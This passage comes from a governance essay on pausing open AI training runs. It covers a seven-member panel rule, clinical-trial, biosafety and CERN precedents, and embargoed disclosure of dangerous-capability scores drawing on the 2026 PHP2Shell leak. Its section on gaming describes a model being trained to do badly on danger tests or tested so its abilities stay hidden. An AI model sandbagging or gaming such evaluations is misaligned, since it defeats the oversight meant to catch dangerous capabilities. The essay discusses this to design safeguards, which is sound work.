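3. Any one member may stop the run for 24 hours, once per run.
4. The engineer on duty stops the job within 30 minutes, saves a full checkpoint and halts the publication of new ones. The engineers may not restart the run on their own authority.
5. A pause lasts 14 days. If panel members called it, it then ends automatically unless four of them vote for another 14 days.
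6. If a test score caused the pause, it continues until the model passes a harder set of tests and five members vote to restart. Ending any pause early requires the same.
7. No panel member works on the run, and at most two have the same employer. Changes to these rules take effect after 30 days, and never during a pause.

The 24-hour stop gives the project the benefit of a one-vote rule with little delay. One worried member can stop the run for a day while the others look at the evidence, and a second signature turns the stop into a full pause. At the false-alarm rates used earlier, needless stops would delay a safe run by slightly less than one day in total over ten reviews, well within the reserve that Marin planned for its 535B run.

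The length of the full pause follows Lido's formula, which is twice the reaction time plus one day. If testers need three days to repeat a test and the panel needs three days to vote, the reaction time is six days and the formula gives 13 days, which the rule rounds up to two weeks. Alaga and Schuett also relay a suggestion that developers plan other work for the idle computers, which would make a pause cheaper.

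An early restart requires new test results as well as votes. Suppose two members have spotted a real danger and the other five have noticed nothing. If a simple majority were enough, the five could restart the run the same evening. The pause ends automatically after 14 days so that two nervous members can't stop a run indefinitely. Without that limit, Dial's argument that an unfinished model is a serious loss would give the team a strong reason to reject the rule altogether.

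On a run with many independent contributors, the project would have to apply the fourth clause through whatever coordinates them, such as Covenant-72B's validator.

The rule gives one small group authority over one decision, which avoids the slow compromises that a developer from EleutherAI saw in BigScience's committees. Any pause would still be voluntary in Alaga and Schuett's sense. If the people who control the compute account ignored the panel, nobody could force them to stop, although the public could see from the training records that they had carried on.

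### Gaming and capture

If the threshold is public, developers know exactly what score to avoid. They could train the model to do badly on the test without making it less dangerous, or test it in a way that doesn't bring out its full abilities. Alaga and Schuett call this an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A score can also be too low by accident. A leak of test questions lowered the mathematics score of Marin's 32B model, and a similar leak could make a dangerous model look safer than it was.

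Alaga and Schuett recommend private test questions, some secrecy about methods, and long tests in which people interact with the model. An open project can follow part of this advice by publishing the stopping score and the subject of each test but keeping the questions private until the run ends. Anyone can inspect an open project's training data and settings, unlike a company's, so a developer who wanted to manipulate the score would have to do much of the work in public. If the model passes every test but still behaves alarmingly, two panel members can stop the run under the second clause.

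If the project kept the threshold secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had moved the threshold after seeing a bad result. A panel that stopped the run also couldn't show that it had followed the rule.

In a project that anyone can join, a competitor might also try to place its own people on the panel to trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors, and that a lagging one might do so to catch up. The specimen rule limits what such members could achieve. They would need two signatures and a written reason that everyone can examine, and the pause would end after two weeks without two more votes. They could then call another pause, so the project would also need a way to remove members who abuse the power, as Optimism's council can dismiss its deputy.

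The panel is more likely to be captured by people who don't want the run to stop. A company that supplies the computers or the staff could fill the panel with friendly members who never raise an alarm. The limit of two members per employer helps, but it doesn't cover people who depend on the same donor. One answer is to give individual members more power. For one part of its system, Lido proposed letting any member of a committee stop new deposits, so that one honest member would be enough even if most of the others were conspiring to steal money. The 24-hour stop works in a similar way.

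The company could also abolish the panel. According to L2BEAT, the team behind a network called Scroll dissolved its security council without a vote of the token holders. L2BEAT's researchers thought such a change should have taken at least 30 days, and the delay in the seventh clause is based on that figure. On an 80-day run, 30 days gives contributors time to object and donors time to ask why the company wants to abolish the panel.

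## How have public research bodies halted their own work?

No open AI project seems to have given an independent panel the power to stop a training run. Medical researchers have worked with independent safety boards since the 1960s, and biologists have twice agreed to suspend experiments that might be dangerous. Physicists at CERN instead published a review of the risks before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider. In each case it matters who could stop the work, what those people could see, how much they kept secret and why everyone else complied.

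### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, some patients usually get a new treatment and others get a placebo or the usual care. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which. Somebody still has to check whether the treatment is hurting people, so many trials have a data monitoring committee, a small board that regularly compares the groups during the trial.

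The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly recommends a data monitoring board when patients are at risk of death or serious illness. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the board advises the trial's sponsor, which makes the decision. Apart from their fee, members should have no financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. They should not help run the trial, and people known for strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. The board works under a written charter, which members should accept before they see any results.

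Some charters and protocols set numerical limits. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the protocol for a trial in patients whose colorectal cancer has spread within the abdomen. A board made up of a surgeon, an oncologist and a statistician reviews the results after 80, 160 and 240 patients have finished treatment. The trial ends at the first review if fewer than half of the patients on the new treatment have had complete surgery, or if major complications are at least 20% higher in that group. The trial's steering committee makes the final decision, but it must tell the ethics committee whenever it rejects the board's advice. An AI project could easily copy this reporting requirement.

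Other boards rely more on judgment. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, the board's guide for halting is a difference of at least three standard errors between the groups. The limit is strict because a board that looks often enough will eventually see a difference by chance. If it reviewed a harmless drug ten times and stopped at the usual 5% significance level, it would have about a 19% chance of a false alarm. At three standard errors, the chance is about 0.3% per review and less than 3% over ten reviews. The FDA notes that boards usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

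One of FDA's examples is a trial of hormone replacement therapy whose board had a specific plan for detecting an increase in breast cancer. The trial was part of the US government's Women's Health Initiative, and 16,608 women took either estrogen with progestin or a placebo. It was supposed to last about eight and a half years, but on 31 May 2002, after the women had been followed for an average of 5.2 years, the board recommended stopping it. Breast cancer had crossed the limit set in advance, and an overall index suggested that the treatment was doing more harm than good. The investigators had counted 166 invasive breast cancers among 8,506 women taking hormones and 124 among 8,102 taking the placebo, or 38 and 30 cases a year for every 10,000 women. Detecting this difference required comparing the two groups, because a doctor with a few dozen of these patients could not have noticed it.

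The secrecy protects that comparison. If doctors learned halfway through that a drug seemed to be failing, they might stop enrolling patients, and the sponsor might change the trial to rescue the result. Early differences also often disappear. The interim comparison therefore goes only to the board and the statisticians who prepare it. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, call confidentiality and independence best practices, but acknowledge that confidentiality is still controversial in some situations. The hormone trial's investigators made an exception in 2000 and 2001, when they told participants about early increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but they continued the trial because the overall balance of benefits and harms was unclear. In *ADEPT*, a trial of feeding schedules for premature babies, the organizers don't see the interim results,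 but anyone associated with the trial can write to the board about a possible harm.

Live public training curves remove this protection. Public loss curves let an outsider help with Marin's unstable 32B run, but live scores on a test for dangerous capabilities would make the test easier to game, and funders or competitors could put pressure on the panel before it had met. A single noisy result might also cause public alarm. However, outsiders could see whether the panel had ignored a bad score, whereas trial participants have to trust the board until the trial is over.

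Blinding matters less for a training run in one respect, because the computation proceeds in the same way whoever is watching. The specimen rule for a panel of seven already has independent members and limits fixed in advance, and a project could add a channel for raising concerns. In an 80-day training run, as in a short trial, a board might meet too late to be useful. For short trials, FDA suggests building in pauses for review, for example before doctors raise the dose, and a project could do the same.

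### The 2012 pause on bird flu research

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but rarely spreads between them. In 2011, two teams separately created viruses based on H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as substitutes for people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands altered H5N1 itself, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin made a hybrid with a human flu virus. Many people feared that such a virus might escape or that somebody might use the published method to make a weapon.

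On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They agreed not to do work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with live viruses that already spread among ferrets, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), a report by CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center. Fouchier acknowledged that they were worried a government might stop the research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies through one of its institutes, said it would also observe the pause.

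The pause in H5N1 research held partly because few people had to be persuaded. According to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* (2013), only four or five groups were doing this kind of work when the pause began. They needed secure laboratories and government approval, and many H5N1 researchers depended on NIH grants. A group that broke the pause would have had trouble hiding it from the rest of the field if it published its results.

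The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted 369. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending it until the authorities had clarified the safety conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, were arguing that some countries had met this condition and that waiting for every other country was unreasonable. Michael Osterholm, who directs the Minnesota center, had predicted at the start that 60 days would be too short. An AI project that sets a date for ending a pause should expect the same pressure to extend it if the necessary tests or rules don't yet exist.

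### The dispute over the methods

The pause did not cover publication. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, had recommended in late 2011 that both papers be published without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals were willing, provided somebody found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

The board reconsidered in March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers and supplied more information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. The majority concluded that the mutations described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data could help health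 officials monitor wild viruses, and that withholding it might damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefit, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance couldn't detect a dangerous strain quickly enough.

The Dutch government treated submission of the paper to a foreign journal as an export that needed a license. Fouchier had threatened to submit it without one, but he applied under protest and received the license in April, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). Without a license, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). His employer later challenged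 the requirement in court and lost. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his license, so it remained unsettled whether such a submission requires one.

Both papers were in print by June 2012, seven months before the pause ended. The researchers had stopped making new viruses, but anyone could read how they had made the earlier ones, much as the training recipe of a paused public AI project stays available. NSABB's members concluded that people should look for such dangers early in a project rather than when a paper is ready for publication.

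### How the pause ended

The researchers who started the pause also decided when it was over. All 39 signatories of *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) signed a second letter a year later, along with one other scientist. In that letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), they declared that the pause had met its aims in some countries. They told scientists not to restart where governments had yet to set conditions, which included the United States and US-funded laboratories elsewhere.

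Funding now determined who could resume. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* (2013) confirmed that US-funded researchers had agreed to hold off until the government finished its funding rules. Fouchier defended going ahead without the Americans by asking, "If this had been the Netherlands, would the U.S. wait?"

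Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He said nobody had independently compared the risks with the benefits, and that researchers and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings. The journal *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment, though it said the pause had led to better explanations of safety measures and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. In CIDRAP's *Feds unveil new policies for 'dual-use' H5N1 research*, an official judged that both original studies would probably have passed the US funding rules that followed in February 2013, after more discussion beforehand.

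The US government imposed later controls. In 2014 it suspended funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and in 2017 HHS, the US health department, lifted the suspension when it adopted a broader system of review. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for research whose risks the government considers unacceptable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories would obstruct work on infectious diseases. For now the policy covers only federally supported research, so privately funded laboratories can still do the prohibited work. A similar rule for AI would not cover a volunteer project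 funded by a private donor.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The flu researchers modeled their pause partly on one from the 1970s. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They generally used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so they worried that altered bacteria might infect people and pass on dangerous genes.

In July 1974, a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) describes the first type as experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second as those that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The committee urged caution, but not a halt, for experiments with other animal DNA.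 It also asked the US National Institutes of Health to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Several of the 11 signatories did this kind of research themselves, so the restriction they asked others to accept would also apply to them. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The committee couldn't inspect laboratories, so this presumably means that no violations came to light. Few laboratories had mastered the techniques, and their leaders mostly knew one another.

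The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. The National Library of Medicine says 150 scientists attended, while Time's *DOOMSDAY* gives 134. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be attempted. NIH issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) treats 1976 as the end of the moratorium.

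The voluntary halt that Berg's committee requested had to last only seven months before scientists agreed on terms for resuming, and a funder soon made those terms partly binding. The committee helped keep the halt short by limiting its request to particular experiments and asking for the meeting and the guidelines in the same letter. The flu researchers announced their pause before anyone had scheduled a conference or agreed on conditions for restarting, which probably prolonged it.

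### CERN's safety reviews

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, never stopped the Large Hadron Collider over the dangers critics feared. The collider smashes protons together at very high energies in a 27-kilometer ring. Some people worried that the collisions might create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

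In 2003, a study group found no danger from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Five physicists updated its work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* in June 2008, three months before the collider started. They argued mainly that particles from space have been hitting the Earth for billions of years with at least as much energy as the LHC's collisions. They estimated that the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs had already taken place on Earth without destroying it.

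Critics replied that anything created by a particle from space would be moving so fast that it would probably fly through the planet, while something created in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined this for black holes. An electrically charged one would slow down and stop inside the Earth even if a particle from space had created it. A neutral one might pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap it, and astronomers can see very old examples of both. If such black holes could destroy a planet quickly enough to matter, those stars should not have survived. The physicist Rainer Plaga then suggested that a black hole might give off dangerous amounts of radiation without growing much. Giddings and Mangano answered that his scenario was inconsistent.

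Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general objection in *Probing the Improbable*. A safety argument may itself contain a mistake, so the full probability of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. With these invented numbers, the total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Having several independent arguments reduces this problem, which is a good reason to publish them and let critics look for mistakes.

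Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, so it was far less independent than a trial board. To guard against bias, CERN published the reasoning and had a committee of outside scientists examine it. Critics could argue against the project but had no power to halt it. Two of them asked a federal court in Hawaii to do so in March 2008, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in late September, after the first beam had circulated. By then an electrical fault had damaged some of the magnets, and CERN had readily stopped the collider, which stayed shut down for more than a year.

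### How far the precedents apply to a volunteer AI project

| Case | Who could stop the work | What they could see | What was secret | What made a stop hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The sponsor or steering committee, on the board's advice | The board saw results by treatment group | Interim comparisons | The sponsor controlled the trial |
| H5N1 research | The research groups; later their governments and funders | Their own experiments | Methods, until publication in 2012 | A small field, scarce laboratories, shared funders |
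| Recombinant DNA | The research groups; later NIH for its grantees | Little evidence about the risk | Little | A small field, peer pressure, then grant conditions |
| CERN | CERN and its member states | The design and the physics | Little about the feared risks | No safety stop took place, but only one such machine existed |
| Volunteer AI project | Whoever controls the computers or coordinates them | Public training records and any danger tests | Little, unless the project delays some results | Control of its own computers; little hold over copies |

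In both biology cases, a few dozen people could speak for nearly everyone able to do the work, but an AI project's maintainers can't speak for strangers who have downloaded its checkpoint. Many more than five organizations could afford to finish a large training run. Some contributors also use pseudonyms and have no career in the field to lose.

Publishing the flu methods was also less final than publishing a checkpoint would be. A reader of Fouchier's paper still needed a laboratory, the right materials and considerable skill to make the virus, while anyone who downloads a checkpoint already has the model.

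A donor of computing power could require a safety panel as a condition of the grant, as NIH did with its guidelines. This would bind the project even if its volunteers disagreed, but it would not bind anyone who continued the run with other money. Letting the people who do the work decide when to restart it is also risky, because in the flu pause even a justified decision looked self-interested to their critics.

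Trial boards are the best precedent for the panel itself, but they have an easier question. They can compare patients who received the treatment with similar patients who did not, and the harm they look for happens to people in the trial. A training run has no control group, and the harm would mostly come later, to people outside the project, so the panel would have to infer it from tests of what the model can do.

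CERN's physicists could point to billions of years of natural collisions, but nothing comparable exists for a new AI model. The nearest substitute is experience with similar models already in use, which provides little evidence about an ability that none of them has. An open project could still follow CERN by publishing its risk review, and the critics' objections, before the run begins. Deciding not to proceed is most effective at that stage, because no checkpoint exists for anyone else to continue training.

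## How can a dangerous capability be reported when all results are public?

A project that tests for dangerous capabilities during training has to decide who sees the results first. Marin's measurements normally go straight to a public page while the model trains. BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow to build models that write code, also opened the training dashboards of its first models to the public in November 2022, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). If such a dashboard included a test of hacking ability, an alarming score could become public before anyone had checked it or warned the people at risk.

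A clinical trial's board would normally keep interim results private until the trial ended. An open project could not do this with all its results and remain very open, but it could publish some parts of a result immediately and withhold others.

### What a project can disclose

Suppose a project finds that its half-trained model is good at breaking into computers. The table lists five things the project could publish, roughly from safest to most dangerous.

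| What the project could publish | Who benefits | How it could help someone misuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| That it ran the test | Contributors and funders, who can see that the project kept to its schedule | Hardly at all |
| The score | Other developers, and defenders who need to know what attackers may soon be able to do | Shows that the model is worth getting |
| The test questions | Researchers who want to check or reuse the test | Lets a developer train a model to do badly on them; some questions may contain hints |
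| The method of elicitation | Researchers who want to reproduce the score | Shows how to get the most out of the model |
| The checkpoint | Researchers who want to study the ability or remove it | Supplies the ability itself |

Elicitation means bringing out the full extent of what a model can do, for example by trying many prompts, giving it software tools or training it briefly on similar tasks. Without it, a test can badly underestimate a model. But a full account of the method is close to a set of instructions for bringing out the capability, so publishing it is usually riskier than publishing the score.

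Delaying the score achieves little if the checkpoint and the questions are already public, because anybody with enough hardware can run the test. A project that wants time to think therefore has to test each checkpoint before publishing it. Networks such as Psyche and Covenant-72B can't do this, since every participant already has the current weights.

A project can also give away an alarming result by withholding it, because if it posts ordinary scores at once, people will notice the missing point on the graph. It could avoid this by delaying every dangerous-capability score by the same number of days. A pause would still be visible because the public loss curve would stop. If it stopped an hour after a scheduled test, onlookers would guess why. Realistically, the project can keep the method and the checkpoint private for a while, but it can't hide that something is wrong.

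### Embargoes in open-source software

Open-source programmers face a similar problem when they find a security flaw. Their code and most of their discussion are public, so if they described the flaw in the usual place, attackers could exploit it before anyone had a fix. They therefore practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers. A small group confirms it and prepares a fix under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. The group then publishes the fix with an explanation, and users update their software.

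An AI project could do much of this with tools it already has. GitHub, where Marin holds its public discussions, has a private reporting feature that keeps the discussion of a flaw and the fix in one place. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026), which covers software written in the PHP programming language, warns that these reports have no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the person who found the flaw have to agree on the timing themselves.

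The linux-distros mailing list has stricter rules. Many companies and volunteer groups distribute their own versions of Linux, a free operating system, and their security staff use this private list to prepare fixes at the same time. In its published policy, Openwall, which runs the list, limits embargoes to 14 days and prefers them to last less than seven. Whoever reports a flaw must propose a publication date in the first message. Members can share the information only with colleagues who need it to protect users and who accept the same terms. A member who causes a leak must tell the list urgently, investigate how far the information spread and explain how they will prevent another.

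When the embargo ends, the reporter must post enough detail on oss-security, a public mailing list, for people outside the group to fix the flaw. Reporters can usually hold back code that carries out an attack, and Openwall encourages them to publish it between one and 30 days later. An AI project could similarly publish the score first and the elicitation method later.

For its list, Openwall also generally treats a flaw as public if a fix is already in a public repository, even if nobody has announced the flaw. It occasionally makes exceptions for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When members of the oss-sec mailing list discussed a broader exception, one warned that distributors would probably have to hold back their updates, leaving most Linux users exposed to flaws that some attackers could work out from the kernel's public code changes and discussions. An AI project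 would have the same problem if it embargoed a result that others could get by testing a public checkpoint.

These groups rely heavily on trust. According to documentation posted to the oss-sec mailing list, the Linux kernel's security team is not a formal body and so can't sign non-disclosure agreements. A group of volunteers handling test results could easily be in the same position.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

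Two critical flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, recently put this system under severe strain. They could let a stranger run code on a web server, and about 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP.

A developer noticed the first signs of a security flaw in PHP in 2024, but nobody then knew how to turn them into an attack. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes how work on the flaw then stalled and restarted for months, because the security team worked by consensus and couldn't choose between several imperfect fixes. The foundation, which funds some of PHP's developers, calls this "a structural failure", and the team has started moving to majority decisions. Because the discussion was private, outsiders couldn't complain about the delay.

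On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack. According to the foundation, OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and another security firm, Wiz, did so on 24 August. The fault stayed secret for ten weeks after Calif's report, five times the limit on linux-distros. During that time, PHP's developers wrote a fix, and the group arranged for some large web hosts and distributors to get it early.

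They planned to release the fix on Thursday, 22 October. Two days before that, a Hacker News forum user posted that two serious flaws were coming and gave their catalogue numbers, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The user later said they hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

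The post soon disappeared, but screenshots had already spread. The security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of the attack and that people everywhere began hunting for the flaws. PHP's developers brought the release forward to Wednesday afternoon.

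On Wednesday morning, more than six hours before the new release time, the software distributor Chainguard published the fix. It had received an advance copy so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. Attackers could now study the fix to find the flaws, while most PHP users had nothing to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argues that those reports are unconvincing and that Chainguard was wrong to publish.

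Some attackers do seem to have had a head start. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, three days before the forum post. This makes Lorenc's concern more reasonable, but it doesn't show that one company should have decided for everyone else. The case is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, since the recipient most willing to publish determined when the secret came out.

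Because of the leak, authorities in the UK alone took more than 30 government services offline while they installed the fix. Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that coordinated disclosure worked. The embargo largely held, and the first wave of mass hacking he had expected didn't come. He also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. TechTarget's account of a disclosure that "unravels" is compatible with this, since it concentrates on the last two days, by which time some of the largest hosts had probably protected themselves.

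In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026), Alexandre Daubois writes that the rumors were right about the severity but wrong about most of the practical details, and left out the temporary remedy that helped. An AI project with an embargo should therefore have a short, accurate statement ready in case of a leak. It could also reserve the right to release early if details become public or attacks begin, as PHP's developers did on 20 October.

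### Where the analogy fails

PHP's embargo ended with a fix that protected everyone who installed it, but the project can't patch copies of a published checkpoint that other people have already downloaded. Even if it releases a safer version, anyone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one.

Any repair therefore has to happen somewhere else, such as in the software the model could help someone attack. If the model gives serious help with biological weapons, there may be nothing anyone could fix in two weeks, or even two years.

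This makes it hard to say when the secrecy should end. The kernel's security team counts an embargo from the day a fix is available, whereas linux-distros counts from the first message, according to a proposed addition to the kernel's documentation archived by Patchew. If an AI project followed the kernel team's practice and no fix was ever found, the embargo period would never begin and the finding could stay secret indefinitely. The linux-distros method is better here because the embargo ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

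Other people are also more likely to find a dangerous capability themselves. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, which are all highly skilled, each found the PHP fault within two weeks. Someone much less skilled could discover a public checkpoint's abilities by running a well-known test.

A test score is also harder to confirm than a software flaw. A security researcher can usually show that an attack works, but a score depends on the questions and on how hard the testers tried. A panel could therefore spend the whole embargo disagreeing in good faith about whether there was anything to report. False alarms are common even in software. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

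The analogy works best when nobody outside the project has the checkpoint, because the project can still use an embargo to decide whether to release it. The project could publish its code and loss curves immediately but release each checkpoint two weeks later, after testing it for dangerous capabilities. Contributors would lose some ability to check the work as it happened, but this is a modest drawback.

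### Proposals for AI

A developer may be unable to fix a dangerous capability, so it makes sense to tell people who can prepare for it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues, proposes an early-warning system. A dual-use capability is one that could help both attackers and defenders, such as skill at finding software flaws. Anyone who found evidence of such a capability would report it to a central coordinator. Some reports would be voluntary, and the law might require others. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to defenders, who would analyze them further and respond. The system is meant to give the US government, AI developers and others as much time as possible to act.

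This proposal fits the problem better than ordinary software disclosure because the warning goes to people who could be harmed or could protect others, and doesn't depend on a patch for the model. A small project would also benefit from a coordinator that knew whom to tell, since its contributors probably wouldn't. But the coordinator would hold a collection of the findings that attackers most want. The proposal is also centered on the United States, and contributors elsewhere might object if their project warned one government before telling them.

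*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses more on outsiders who find flaws in AI systems. It recommends standard reports, so that a developer can quickly see which system is affected and how to reproduce the problem. It also recommends that developers run disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers acting in good faith from legal action. Because one flaw can occur in several companies' models, it proposes a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

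An open project has less need for legal protection for outside testers, because it already invites people to examine its work. A standard report would be more useful. A finding from a stranger on Discord might be a serious warning, a misunderstanding or an attempt to stop the run, and a report that identifies the checkpoint and the test would help the panel tell which. If someone had already copied the checkpoint, the project could use a shared system for passing on reports to warn the developers of any models built from it, though this would not remove the capability from those models.

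Several government bodies could receive such a warning today, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Commission's AI Office. Their work on advanced models is mainly with companies. The US government describes its center as industry's main point of contact for testing, and the AI Office has an online tool that lets insiders anonymously report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. None of the three seems to have a channel designed for an open project to report an alarming test score when no law has been broken.

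A project should therefore contact at least one of these bodies before it starts a run, whatever legal deadlines might apply later. It would need a named contact, a secure way to send files and an agreement about who else may see them. Otherwise it could spend the first days of a short embargo looking for the right official.

### What BigCode held back

An open project can withhold something and still disclose that it did so, as BigCode has shown. BigCode trained its StarCoder model on public code from GitHub, some of which was malicious. The project's working group on law, ethics and governance removed the code it had identified as malicious and decided not to release it as a dataset, although security researchers might have found it useful. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) disclosed the decision along with the model in *StarCoder*.

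More than 600 people belonged to BigCode, and anyone in the community could join a working group. If a group couldn't settle a question, a steering committee led by one person from each company could break the tie as a last resort. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on the next model, states that in such decisions BigCode always gave priority to the more responsible option, even if this might limit adoption or future research.

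The project also restricted other material to different degrees. It paid 1,399 people to mark names, passwords and other personal details in 12,000 files of code, so that it could train software to remove them. It published how many details they found and how accurate the software was, but limited access to the marked files. Anyone who accepted the terms of use could download the 6.4 terabytes of processed training data, while only the project's stewards could use the original 102 terabytes.

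Those terms also required users to replace their copies of the data with the most recent usable version, so that BigCode could remove a programmer's code from them on request. Such a requirement works reasonably well with users who intend to comply, but it would hardly restrain someone who had downloaded a checkpoint to misuse it. The license on the StarCoder model, which restricts harmful uses, has the same limitation.

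The malicious code is a limited precedent for a dangerous test result. Much of it was probably still available on GitHub, so by withholding the dataset, BigCode mainly avoided collecting the code for attackers. The working group was also dealing with a familiar danger and had no training run to stop at the time. But it published its decision and the reason for it while withholding the harmful material, and a project could do the same with an elicitation method.

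### Should an open project have a confidential channel?

Supporters of a confidential channel can argue that people will keep secrets whether or not the project has a rule. A contributor who finds something frightening and has nowhere to report it must either publish it or quietly tell a few friends. Nobody else would know who those friends were or how long they intended to stay silent. With one small channel, the project can decide in advance who will be told and how long they will stay silent, and it gets time to repeat the test and warn defenders. PHP's embargo is good evidence that such a channel can work on a large scale for at least several weeks.

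Opponents can reply that any such channel creates insiders, who learn about a danger before everyone else and could use the information to help an employer, a customer or a government. Chainguard's early release gave its own customers a fix that other PHP users still lacked. Contributors outside the channel would have to trust the insiders' account, although the main reason to trust the project is that people can check everything. The insiders might also start using the channel for results that are merely embarrassing. PHP's long delay over its first fix shows that a private group can handle a real danger badly without anyone noticing.

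The risk of a leak also grows with the number of insiders. Suppose each has a 2% chance of revealing the secret during an embargo, independently of the others. With ten people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. With 50 it is 64%. The 2% rate is invented, but the example suggests that a project should be slow to add people, even those with a good reason to know.

Some of the objections have practical answers. Openwall publicly debates who may join linux-distros, and warns members that their messages may become public once the flaw is public. PHP's security team includes developers paid by the PHP Foundation but runs separately from it, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). An AI project could likewise publish the names of everyone in the channel and keep the channel independent of the donor that supplies the computers.

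The objections are strongest against a channel with no time limit or defined purpose. A narrow one seems worth its cost, because an open project can't take back a checkpoint or an elicitation method once it has published them. It could use the panel of seven from the specimen rule and work as follows:

1. Before launch, the project publishes its list of tests, the names of everyone who will see the results first, and the longest permitted delay.
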